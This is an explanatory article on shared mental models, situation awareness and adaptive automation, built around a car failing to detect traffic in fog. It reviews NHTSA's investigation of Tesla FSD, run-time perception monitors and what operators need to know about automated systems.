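# Shared mental models between human operators and adaptive automation

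## Mental models, situation awareness and adaptive automation

People who supervise automated systems rely on a general understanding of how the system works, which human-factors researchers call a *mental model*, and on an awareness of what is happening at the moment. Team members have a *shared mental model* when their understandings agree on the points they need in common. Psychologists developed the idea for human crews, and researchers have since applied it to people who work with machines. It is harder to apply there because a machine has no mind to compare with the operator's, and because many machines now change how they sense and act after their operators have learned to use them.

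A driver in fog can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose a car steers and brakes itself on a motorway using only camera images, while the driver watches, ready to take over. The car enters a fog bank. The camera images lose contrast, the software stops tracking a slower car ahead, and the car holds its speed. The driver has used this system safely in rain and darkness many times and sees no reason to brake.

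Something similar may have happened on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes of Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The drivers may not have known that anything was wrong or that they needed to intervene, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla that July. At that time, the defect was still only alleged and the investigation was open.

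In the fog example, the software holds an *environment model*, its current representation of its surroundings, with a level of confidence for each part. The software computes this model from sensor data, relying on a *sensor model*, its assumption about how reliably a sensor reports what is there. If the sensor model still treats the cameras as reliable after the fog has blinded them, the environment model can show an empty road with high confidence. Dense fog may also lie outside the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions that the designers built and tested the system to handle. *Novel conditions* are those outside the envelope, or unlike anything the system was built or trained on.

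The aim for the driver is *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. A dashboard could help by showing, as the fog closed in, how little the cameras were picking up. This would be an example of *display transparency*, which means showing in real time what a system is doing, what information it is using and what it will do next. An account of why the car failed to brake would fall under *explainability*, but it would usually come too late to help this driver.

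### Lasting knowledge and the picture of the moment

A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system or task works, used to explain and predict it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed a theory of them in the early 1980s. In their review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews and colleagues (2022) stress that these models are simplifications, in which people give up some accuracy to get something they can use. They repeat Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. The habit works, though the understanding behind it is wrong. Similarly, a driver can rely on the inaccurate belief that "this car copes with bad weather" until the car meets fog it can't handle.

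The *situation model* is what the driver thinks is happening on this stretch of road now. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) places situation models, which need constant updating, within mental models, which are more general and static.

The mental model shapes the situation model in several ways. It guides the driver's attention, so someone who knows that cameras fail in fog will start searching for tail lights. It also supplies defaults where information is missing, so a driver who expects a warning whenever the cameras fail will assume they are working if no warning comes. And it lets the driver work out what comes next without holding every detail in working memory.

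Experience, particularly of abnormal conditions, also changes people's mental models, but slowly. Andrews and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the pace. Some think the models change gradually, and faster in beginners. Others think they change in spurts, when a person meets a new model that can replace the old one. If the second view is right, a few odd moments in the mist may not change the driver's understanding at all.

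*Situation awareness* is the standard term for how well someone grasps the present situation. Mica Endsley, who introduced the concept, defined it at three levels, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Perceiving what is in the environment. The driver sees grey ahead and reads the speed off the dashboard.
2. Understanding what it means. The driver realises that the cameras can no longer pick out a stationary car in time.
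3. Projecting what will happen next. The driver foresees that the car will reach slow traffic too fast to stop.

The driver easily reaches the first level of situation awareness, perception, because anyone in the car can see the fog. They fail at the second level, comprehension, because their mental model includes nothing about how fog affects cameras. A warning that said only "fog" would give them no new information.

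The two concepts also differ in how well researchers can measure them. Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is to pause a simulation periodically and ask the operator about the state of the world. Researchers have to infer a mental model from answers or behaviour, and Andrews and colleagues complain that studies often confuse the two concepts. A researcher might ask a pilot and copilot what air traffic control will say next, and treat the answers as a test of their knowledge of procedure. But the answers also depend on attention, memory and whether the equipment is working. So an operator who gives better answers with a new display may have better situation awareness but the same mental model as before.

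### From human crews to people and machines

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the shared mental model in 1993 to study how teams train. They hypothesized that teammates who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict one another's needs, and so can act without waiting for instructions. In their account, each person holds up to four models, which cover the task and its procedures, the equipment, the teammates' habits and abilities, and how the team interacts, including who does what and who tells whom. Later writers often combine these into a task model and a team model. For the driver, the effect of fog on cameras belongs to the equipment model, and the question of who brakes belongs to the interaction model. NHTSA's letter raises doubts about the drivers' grasp of both.

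Evidence from human teams broadly supports the hypothesis. Andrews and colleagues cite a field study of 71 military combat teams by Lim and Klein (2006), in which teams performed better when their members had similar models of the task and of the teamwork. This is a correlation, and members of good teams may simply develop similar models. Other researchers hold that teams depend more on interaction than on shared knowledge. Nancy Cooke, who developed many of the measures, also pointed out that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". She therefore proposed measuring accuracy as well, including how accurately each member knows what a teammate's role requires. In her studies, this knowledge of teammates' roles tended to become more accurate over time, and performance rose with it.

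A parallel pair of terms describes knowledge of the current situation. *Team situation awareness* is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. *Shared situation awareness* is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know for their decisions. The overlap in what they need to know can be small. A driver does not need the software's estimate of every lane marking, but both driver and software need the position of the car in front.

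Researchers took some time to extend these ideas to machines. In 2010, Jonker and colleagues offered an analysis that treated people and software agents interchangeably. In 2017, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed, but did not fully build, a detailed computational framework for robots that would keep track of their human teammates, including by estimating their workload from heart rate. Gervits and colleagues then implemented the framework across several robots and in 2020 claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in human-agent teams.

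Andrews and colleagues reasonably object that a model is shared only when two parties' knowledge overlaps, so one party cannot have a shared model alone. The 2017 framework gives a robot a detailed model of its human partner but no way to check that model against what the partner knows. In the 2020 study, the robots shared knowledge with each other, but the researchers did not elicit the human's mental model. As of 2022, the reviewers could find no study that had taken measurements from both the human and AI members of a team, and no version of the human-AI concept that had been quantitatively linked to better performance. The case for the concept still relied heavily on results from all-human teams.

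A deeper difficulty is that a mental model, in the psychologist's sense, is a structure in human long-term memory, which a car does not have. Andrews and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at expectations instead of inner structure. They count a system's predictions about its surroundings or its teammates as its side of the shared model if those predictions can lead to useful action in advance. By that standard, the car's software has a task model, since parts of it represent the road. It would normally have no team model, because a system designed for one task usually makes no inferences about the person using it.

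Jonker and colleagues define "shared" as agreement. To test for it, one can ask the driver and the software the same questions, such as how far away the nearest car is and who brakes if it stops, and compare their answers. This requires no claims about minds, though getting answers out of a deep-learning system can be very hard. The definition deliberately leaves out accuracy, which has an awkward result. If the driver and the software both mistakenly believe a foggy road is clear, they agree perfectly even though they are about to hit something.

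A more useful test for a supervisor is how accurately they understand the machine. Andrews and colleagues point out that much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed, so there is a correct set of expectations about that behaviour for the person to adopt. The driver should know that the cameras work poorly in fog, whether or not the software represents that fact. A good supervisor's picture of the road will sometimes differ from the car's, and the supervisor will know that it does. Such differences are likely to be common, since people and machines gather information through different sensors and, as the National Academies committee notes, probably interpret it through quite different models.

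The committee also suggests that a system may need a model of its own performance and limits so that it can alert a person to step in. It calls this AI self-awareness, without implying consciousness. Tesla's system for detecting degraded cameras is a modest example, and the defect that NHTSA alleges is a failure of this detection system.

### Two meanings of adaptive automation

The term *adaptive automation* came into use in the 1990s for systems that change how much of the task they do. The machine takes over some work when the operator is overloaded and gives it back later. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe the narrow form, in which a detected change in the person's state, such as physiological signs of high workload, triggers a response the designer set in advance. Automation is usually called *adaptable* instead if the operator decides when to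 hand work over. Zhou and Liao (2022) also draw this distinction in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*.

Andrews and colleagues describe mixed results from moving tasks back and forth between operators and automation. Designers struggled to know when to make a switch and how to make it without disrupting the operator's work. The paper reports a broad consensus that systems should switch sparingly and make each switch clear as it happens, and that operators need training to understand the changes. Automating lower-level tasks tended to work best.

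In the wider sense, adaptive automation changes how it senses, interprets or acts while in use, even if the person's share of the work stays the same. Lyons and colleagues would call the more capable systems of this sort autonomy, because they learn and can respond to situations that nobody designed them for. Zhou and Liao's proposal is adaptive partly in this sense and partly in the narrower one. They want a construction-site alarm whose threshold changes with the type of scene and with how well the operator is spotting hazards. The system would infer the operator's performance from brain activity. To see whether this was feasible, they recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers as they judged 120 site photographs as safe or hazardous. They also tested continual learning, a family of techniques for training a model on new scenarios without losing what it learned from old ones.

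Such an alarm might stay silent about an unguarded edge in the morning and sound for a similar one after lunch. The operator cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the site has become more dangerous or the threshold has moved.

A system can also change because its maker updates it, even if it doesn't learn from use. According to NHTSA, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it sent its new system for detecting degraded cameras to existing cars by software update. The way an owner's car detected degraded cameras could therefore change overnight.

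Changes like these upset the division between lasting and current knowledge. The National Academies committee argues that people could rely on a stable mental model of who does what while person and machine had fixed jobs, but once jobs shift during operation, people have to keep track of them as part of situation awareness. The same should be true of sensing. A driver used to be able to learn just once how well the car handles fog, but if the answer can change, the driver has to learn it again.

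### Out of the loop

Even automation that never changes can make it harder for its supervisor to stay aware of the situation. Driving by hand maintains awareness more or less automatically, because steering and braking require constant looking and the driver learns something about the road from every movement of the wheel. A driver who only monitors has to keep looking without a control task that requires it. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness that occurs when people watch automation instead of doing the task. They notice trouble late and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act.

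Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a mild example. Zhou and Liao cite work in which drivers found it less effortful than manual driving, and other work suggesting that it may lower vigilance and increase distraction. The system removes some of the effort that keeps a driver informed during manual driving.

The loss can affect all three of Endsley's levels. The driver may look away and miss the fog. A driver who is watching the road may still not know that the software has lost track of the car in front, because the controls feel no different. A driver who does not know what the software has detected will also find it hard to predict whether the car will brake. There is probably a slower effect as well. Cognitive skills decay without use, as Andrews and colleagues note, and people refine their mental models by dealing with abnormal conditions. A driver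 whose car handles nearly everything gets little practice at using those skills or dealing with those conditions.

The older kind of adaptive automation offers a partial remedy, because it can leave work with the person until help is needed. Zhou and Liao describe an experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) in which a target-recognition aid switched on depending on how well operators performed a separate change-detection task. This was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness than having no aid or having it on all the time. However, the aid did not change how it recognised targets, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that alter their own sensing.

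The National Academies committee uses the term "on the loop" for oversight of processes so fast, or so full of data, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person can switch the automation off or change its settings afterwards. The driver in the fog, by contrast, must react quickly, because the car's design assumes that the driver will step in before the crash. That leaves a few seconds to rebuild all three levels of awareness, starting from a mental model that assumes the cameras work.

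## How a system's picture of its surroundings forms, changes and fails

The car in the fog builds its model of the environment through a chain of calculations. Each step discards some information and fills some gaps with assumptions, and the driver sees only the final result.

### From signal to prediction

A camera records brightness and colour, and a lidar records distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, but neither records objects. A single camera image contains no direct measure of distance, lidar returns become sparser as distance increases, and neither sensor can detect a child behind a parked van. Fog reduces contrast before the light reaches the camera, and later processing can't recover what was lost.

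A detector, usually a neural network, then turns the signal into a list of objects. Each entry has a box marking where the object is, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The designers choose a threshold for the score, and the software drops everything below it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a threshold of 0.695 for a detector that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. A runway that scored 0.6 would have been missing from the output. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call such misses silent, because the software that plans the vehicle's path receives no sign that anything is missing.

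Fusion combines the results from several sensors, weighting each according to its sensor model. Standard methods often treat the sensors' errors as independent, so two sensors that agree count for much more than one. But fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and their agreement that the road is empty is then weaker evidence than these methods calculate. The software also has to decide whether a radar echo and a box drawn around an object in the camera image belong to the same object. A mistake can make it merge two cars into one or list the same car twice.

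Tracking links detections over time. If a lorry briefly hides a motorbike, the tracker estimates the motorbike's position by assuming that it kept moving as before. Some objects in an environment model are therefore extrapolations. Many trackers also wait for several detections before adding a new object, which prevents false alarms but makes them slower to add real objects.

The system predicts how the tracks will continue, typically by assuming that other road users will keep their speed or behave like those in the training data. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), written when Mica Endsley was the service's chief scientist, describes the functions of a machine's situation model in much the same terms as her three levels of human awareness. It also calls for the model to supply defaults where data are missing. The car and its driver may therefore share a weakness, since both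 fill gaps with assumptions.

A vehicle may start to move before it has finished building its picture of its surroundings. *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu, 2021) describes trials of a US Marine Corps resupply helicopter that flew itself using GPS, lidar and cameras. At least twice, the safety pilot had to take over because the helicopter's picture did not match reality, once to avoid flying into trees. The test team then added a delay before the helicopter moved off, to give the processors longer to build the picture, and saw no more problems of this kind. Costello and Xu take the episode as a hint that sensor degradation affects awareness, but the cause looks more like a shortage of processing time.

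### Four changes that can look alike

The car ahead may disappear from the driver's display because it has turned off the road. The system has then updated its environment model with new evidence, using the same rules as before, so a driver who knows those rules has nothing new to learn about the system.

The system may instead have changed how much it relies on a sensor. If it gives less weight to a fogged camera, an object can fade from the display although nothing on the road has moved. To make this adjustment, the system needs information about the quality of its own data. The U.S. Air Force calls for a "self-health assessment" that tracks how stale and how reliable each piece of information is. A more drastic response is to switch to a fallback mode. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that would switch automatically to simpler, deterministic software when its perception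 models disagreed or the scene was unfamiliar. The initial evaluation tested the monitors for these two conditions separately and only qualitatively, and it did not validate the switch.

Learning or a software update can also change how the system interprets its inputs. The Air Force report treats two possible problems with learning as open questions. If systems keep learning in service, two of the same type may come to behave differently, and operators will struggle to predict either. If designers freeze the learning after training, the system may fail when the world changes.

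Finally, the machine may take on more or less of the task. The environment model can stay the same while the job of acting on it passes between human and machine. The Air Force report calls for control to pass back and forth, with the human normally deciding when. It would let the machine take over unasked in a few cases, such as when the pilot has lost consciousness or a collision is too close for a person to react.

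A fog bank could cause the system to give the camera less weight, drop into a fallback mode and return the steering to the driver, all within a second or two. A driver who notices only the handover will know to steer, but may still trust the display, which shows an empty road.

### What "no detection" is worth in fog

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For a camera that has reported nothing, it reads:

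P(vehicle | no detection) = P(no detection | vehicle) × P(vehicle) ÷ P(no detection)

The vertical bar means "given". In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is ahead. If one is, the camera detects it 95% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in fog. If the road is empty, the camera still reports a vehicle 2% of the time in either weather.

Of 1,000 such moments, 100 have a vehicle ahead and 900 do not. In clear air, the camera misses 5 of the 100 vehicles and correctly reports "no detection" on 882 of the 900 empty roads, so 5 of its 887 "no detection" reports are wrong, or about 0.6%. In fog, it misses 60 vehicles and is still correct on 882 empty roads, so 60 of 942 such reports are wrong, or about 6.4%.

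A system that keeps its clear-air sensor model will report 0.6% in both cases. Its arithmetic is correct, and a display that copied the figure would accurately reflect the environment model, but the driver would see a risk about eleven times too low. A display can therefore mislead people if it shows what the system calculated but leaves out what the system assumed about its sensors.

Fog reduces the reliability of positive reports much less. When the camera reports a vehicle, the true chance that one is there falls from 84% in clear air to 69% in fog. In this example, the driver can still trust most of the vehicles shown on the display and should worry mainly about vehicles the camera has missed.

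Repeated looks make matters worse because each miss raises the car's confidence without good reason. After a second "no detection", a system with the clear-air model lowers its estimate to 0.03%. The true figure in fog would be 4% if the two misses were independent, but it is probably higher because the fog that hid the vehicle in one image also hides it in the next.

The system could estimate risk more accurately even if it were unsure whether there was fog. If it assigned fog a 50% probability, its expected detection rate for vehicles would be 67.5%, and it would report a risk of 3.6%. That is still too low, but it is six times the clear-air model's figure.

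### When degraded sensors stop being good enough

Costello and Xu tried to find the point at which poor sensors make a machine's awareness inadequate for a particular decision. In their simulation, an unmanned surveillance aircraft that cannot defend itself circles over hostile territory. It must withdraw temporarily when an enemy aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles (37 km), and leave for good at 10. The troops below lose its support if it goes too early, but the enemy can attack it if it waits too long.

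The aircraft fuses tracks from a radar and an infrared sensor. Each sensor can be wrong about the enemy's bearing, elevation and range, which makes six sources of error. The researchers set the standard deviation of each error to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for bearing and elevation and nautical miles for range, and ran all 729 combinations. For each run they measured how far the fused track was from the enemy's true position. Four senior naval officers then judged how much error they could accept and still make a sound decision. Their limits were 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and 400 metres at 10.

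Costello and Xu also fitted an equation that predicts the track error from the six sensor errors, and it accounted for about 82% of the variation. At the longer distance, each extra degree of error in bearing or elevation, on either sensor, added between 54 and 61 metres to the track error. Errors in range hardly mattered, and larger radar range errors went with slightly better tracks. That odd result may come from the simulation's design. To make the runs repeatable, the simulation drew the same random numbers every time and only scaled them, so the 729 runs amount to one sample of noise at many sizes. Costello and Xu suggest varying the random draws in future work.

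They tested the equation on 25 new combinations. Its predictions were off by 6% on average at 20 nautical miles and by 9% at 10, with worst cases of 20% and 30%. To allow for this, they lowered the limits on predicted error to 727 and 363 metres, a margin of about 10%. Every prediction that was off by more than 10% was too high, so the equation erred towards caution. In the worst case it predicted an error of 419 metres where the simulation gave 322, so the aircraft's awareness would have counted as inadequate when it was good enough by the officers' standard.

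The study shows how engineers could set such a limit, but its numbers apply to one imaginary mission, in which a single enemy flies straight at the aircraft. An 800-metre error would be far too large for a car. The bigger problem for live use is that the equation requires the size of each sensor's error as an input. An aircraft could use it in flight only if it already had data on how badly its sensors had degraded, and the car in the fog example has no such data.

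### Why perception can be confident about the unfamiliar

A car in fog still looks like a faint car. Objects the system never learned about cause a different problem, because a neural network produces an answer for any input, however strange. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a detector that labelled a giraffe, which was not among the classes it had learned, as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Roughly speaking, a score like this compares the known classes with one another and with empty background. The 0.96 means that the animal looked much more like a horse than like a cow or a bus, but it is little evidence that the animal was any of them.

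Training can also remove the evidence that something is unfamiliar. A network learns features that distinguish its known classes and can discard the rest. If it only has to tell horses from cows, the features that set a giraffe apart from a horse may be useless. Lee and colleagues argue that nothing in training makes the later layers preserve such features, because those layers are used only to separate the known classes.

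Confidence is even less help with objects that the detector misses, because there may be no box to attach a low score to. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a lidar detector's confidence scores could reveal the frames in which it had missed a road user. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a miss is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one. The detector's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include at least one with a high score.

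### Monitors that look for trouble

Because a detector's own score is unreliable, engineers add run-time monitors, separate programs that check the perception software as it operates. Dario and colleagues sort them by what they check. An operating-envelope monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. A model-behaviour monitor checks the network's internal activity or its output for signs of failure. Most researchers use the OOD label more loosely, and many methods with that label would count as model-behaviour monitors in this scheme.

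Lee and colleagues' out-of-distribution detector, PLUM, takes an object's features from the network before the layers that serve only the known classes. It measures how far these features lie from those of known objects, then ranks the result only against known objects that have boxes of similar size and match in whether they touch the edge of the image. The giraffe ranked lower than about 99.8% of comparable known objects. On the standard tests, PLUM's AUROC ranged from 0.915 to 0.975, the best of the methods that used no additional outside model.

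These scores are strong, but the tests are open to doubt. The familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different photo collections, so a method can do well by recognising the style of a collection. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of VOS, an influential earlier method, whose advantage largely disappeared when both kinds of object came from the same collection. PLUM also assesses only the boxes the detector has drawn, so it cannot flag an object the detector missed.

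Ordinary scenery can cause false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that two earlier methods marked tree trunks as unknown objects in lidar scans of forests. In the scenes shown, the paper's own method avoided this error and still detected armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats.

Unfamiliar input is also different from failure, because a network can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen before, and it made an error on 20% of them. Their three monitors together caught about half of those errors. But they also rejected images the detector had handled correctly, which made up 31% of the test set, so fewer than one rejection in four was justified.

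The researchers then added artificial fog. The written operating envelope excluded fog, but the envelope monitor received only the aircraft's position and attitude, so fog could not trigger it. The OOD monitor, which compared properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images, reacted strongly. The table shows what share of the images the detector got wrong, and what share of those it got right, each monitor rejected, calculated from the results of Dario and colleagues.

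| Fog | Images with a detector error | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: good images rejected | Behaviour monitor: errors caught | Behaviour monitor: good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Dense | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

The OOD monitor rejected good and bad images at almost the same rate at every level of fog. It detected fog well but did not identify which foggy images the runway detector would get wrong. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable if something else can land the aircraft. The behaviour monitor separated errors from correct results better, but it missed about three-quarters of the errors.

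*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) found the same gap between unfamiliarity and failure in a person detector. On ordinary photographs, three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods predicted which images contained a missed person with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers' own monitor, which learns from labelled failures, reached 0.93. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. With the alarm threshold set to reject 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% with no monitor.

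Some of that gain may come from recognising crowds, since an image counts as a failure if even one person is missed. The gain was also smaller in new conditions. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66% to 71%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, most of them artworks such as cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29% to 34%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for novel images too, which contradicts its results.

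Researchers use the label "FPR95" for two opposite error rates, so published figures are easy to misread. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) defines it as the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm when the monitor catches 95% of abnormal ones. A monitor that guesses at random scores about 0.95 under either definition, so a high rate can still be better than chance.

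TRIM, a lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, checks a detector's internal activity over four successive frames, covering a second and a half, for signs that the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. When set to catch half the frames with a miss, it also raises a false alarm on 24% of the frames without one. When set to catch 95%, it raises false alarms on 76%, compared with 82% for a version that looked at one frame at a time.

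About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. By Bayes' rule, an alarm at the 95% setting raises the chance of a miss to only 18%, and the monitor would sound on nearly four frames out of five. Silence is more informative, since it lowers the chance to below 4%. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as one signal among several and do not claim that it could work as an alarm by itself. Even a much better monitor would help only if people used its reports well, which experiments would have to test.

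A monitor also needs time to detect a change. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested one that watches for a shift in conditions at the prediction step. It took 8.2 time steps on average to detect the new conditions when it had an exact statistical description of them, and 12.4 when it had none, with about the same rate of false alarms. The paper calls the method ready for deployment, but the longer delay is the realistic one because nobody has described novel conditions in advance. Until the alarm comes, the car keeps planning around predictions that may be wrong.

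## What operators need to know, from analyses of their task

A car's software produces far more readings than a driver could follow, and trying to follow them all would distract the driver from the road. To choose which readings to pass on, human-factors specialists usually start with the operator's job and work out what information it requires.

### From goals to information

In Endsley's *goal-directed task analysis*, an analyst first interviews experienced operators about what they are trying to achieve, which decisions each goal involves, and what they would ideally know when making each decision. The analyst asks about ideal knowledge because operators asked about their current instruments would tend to list what the display already shows. The analyst then sorts the answers by the three levels of situation awareness.

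For the driver in the fog, one goal is to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and one decision is whether to brake or let the car do it. At the level of perception, the driver needs to know the car's speed and how far away its camera can detect another vehicle. Comprehension means comparing the two. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 96 metres at 70 mph, including 75 metres of braking. If the camera's range in the fog is only 60 metres, a car at that speed cannot stop in time for a stationary vehicle that only the camera can detect. Projection means predicting whether the car will slow down by itself. If a display gave only the camera's range, the driver would have to make the comparison and the prediction while driving at 70 mph.

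Information needs also differ by role. A mechanic wants the camera's error codes, which are no use to a driver on the motorway. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of the committee's report that deals mainly with military operations, recommends fitting each display to one role, with filters that let people bring up a teammate's information when they need it.

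The method traditionally covers information that changes during the task and leaves fixed facts about the equipment to training. But updates can change how a car handles fog, so the analysis now has to cover that too.

### The Air Force's questions

In its 2015 report, the U.S. Air Force lists five things that people overseeing an autonomous system must be able to judge:

1. How much confidence should they place in it?
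2. Is it working properly?
3. Is it getting good data?
4. Is it inside the range of situations its programming can handle?
5. Will its actions achieve what they want?

The second and third questions can have different answers. In fog, the car's software may be working as designed on images that show almost nothing. A green "system normal" light would then be accurate but dangerous. The fourth question also needs its own answer, because a clean lens and a sharp image do not help if the software was never trained to recognize the kind of object ahead.

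The report also lists the elements of shared situation awareness. They are the same for the human and the system, since the system may need information on whether the human is fit to take over. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the driver in the example.

| Level | Elements in the Air Force's list | In the fog |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data validity, automation status, task assignments, task status, current goals | The camera images are poor; the car is steering and holding 70 mph |
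| Comprehension | Ability to perform assigned tasks; effects of those tasks on the other party's tasks, on the system and its surroundings, and on the goals | The car can keep its lane but cannot see far enough to stop |
| Projection | Strategies and plans, projected actions | The car will hold its speed |

According to the report, the two parties have to exchange their interpretations and projections as well as their data. A live camera image on the dashboard would give the driver the data but would not show that the software had interpreted the grey area as empty road.

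The report advises designers against adding operating modes, because each one has slightly different rules for the operator to remember. If a system does have modes, the report recommends making the current one obvious. It also advises against directing people's attention to selected parts of a scene unless the selection is highly reliable. A display that puts a bright box around every car it detects may draw the driver's eye away from a car it missed.

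The eleven elements do not include changes in how the system works, so a driver could be aware of all eleven without knowing that an update had changed when the car brakes. The report discusses this problem elsewhere.

### What the National Academies added

The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), another chapter of the same report, combines earlier researchers' lists of what operators need to know. One source is Jessie Chen's situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sorts what a display shows by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The committee found that most lists include what the system is doing and which mode it is in. Researchers also generally agreed that operators need to know its goals, plans and progress.

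The committee's survey also covers why the system behaves as it does, what it can and cannot do, how it might err, how confident it is, and what results it predicts from its actions. Some research adds the system's past reliability. For teams that divide up work as they go, the committee adds who is doing what and how fit each party is to do it.

Fewer sources support including the information that matters most in fog. The committee credits Endsley and Christopher Wickens with the idea of showing which raw data the system uses in its assessments, so that people can see its limits and biases. It credits Joseph Lyons with adding environmental conditions that may affect performance. A designer who included only the generally agreed items could build a display that showed "keeping lane, holding 70 mph, destination Leeds" but nothing about the camera.

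In *Comments on AI Framework*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Endsley (2022) cited the Academies' report for a shorter list of two items: what the AI "thinks is happening", including its confidence, and the state of the AI itself, including whether its picture of the situation is sufficient. Costello and Xu tried to measure that sufficiency for their simulated aircraft. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, slides for a human-factors conference, Endsley (2019) also asked what information the system lacks about the situation. This is the hardest item to supply, since a detector usually has no record of the cars it misses.

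### Four places where uncertainty enters

"Confidence" appears on nearly every list, but it can mean several things. The National Academies use a model by Endsley and Debra Jones, who distinguish uncertainty in the data, comprehension, projection and the decision.

Suppose the car in the fog has a forward radar as well as a camera. The radar picks up a stationary echo 120 metres ahead, but the camera detects nothing.

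Data uncertainty comes from missing, late, noisy or conflicting data and from unreliable sensors. Here the sensors conflict, but the camera's failure to detect anything means little because the object is beyond its range. Comprehension uncertainty concerns what the data mean. Many car radars measure distance and closing speed well but height poorly, so the echo could come from a stopped car or from a sign gantry over the road. Projection uncertainty concerns what will happen next, such as whether a stopped car will move off. Decision uncertainty concerns whether an action will have the intended result. Braking hard could prevent one collision but cause another from behind.

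An invented example shows why it matters which judgment is uncertain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the echo comes from a real object, a 50% chance that a real object is on the road rather than above it, and an 80% chance that an object on the road will still be there when the car arrives. The chance of an obstacle is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38%. Knowing for certain that an object on the road would still be there would raise this only to 48%. If a better look raised the chance that the object was on the road to 95%, the total would rise to 72%.

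So most of the doubt is about what the echo is. The driver could learn this from a message such as "object ahead, camera cannot confirm", but not from a bare "38%" on the dashboard. The message would also give the driver a reason to slow down, which gives both the camera and the driver more time to identify the object.

Applied to this car, the lists and the four kinds of uncertainty lead to the following set of requirements. The entries are illustrative.

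| What the driver needs to know | Camera | Radar | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can register | Lane markings, brake lights, type of vehicle | Distance and closing speed, even in fog | With new hardware or software |
| What it cannot register | Distance directly; anything hidden by fog, glare or dirt | Lane markings and lights; often, whether a still object is on the road or above it | With new hardware or software |
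| Its present health | Picks out cars only within 60 metres | Normal | In seconds |
| What the car is using it for | Steering | Speed and distance | In seconds |
| What the car is ignoring | Faint shapes that score below the threshold | Echoes from stationary objects at motorway speed | In seconds, or with an update |
| What has changed | Its range has halved in the past minute | Since last week's update, the car no longer brakes for echoes the camera has not confirmed | In seconds, or with an update |

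The row on what the car is ignoring is the easiest to leave out. Engineers have often made cruise-control software ignore radar echoes from stationary objects, because otherwise the car would brake for bridges and signs. The radar may well detect a broken-down lorry and the software ignore the echo. A driver who knows only that the car has radar, and that radar works in fog, could reasonably expect the car to stop for the lorry.

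The National Academies call for research into quick ways to convey how and when a system's behaviour has changed, perhaps by comparison with what the person previously understood. A good notice to a driver might therefore read "the car used to slow down for this, and now it won't". A version number with a list of improvements would leave the driver to work out which of their beliefs were out of date.

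### Live display or briefing

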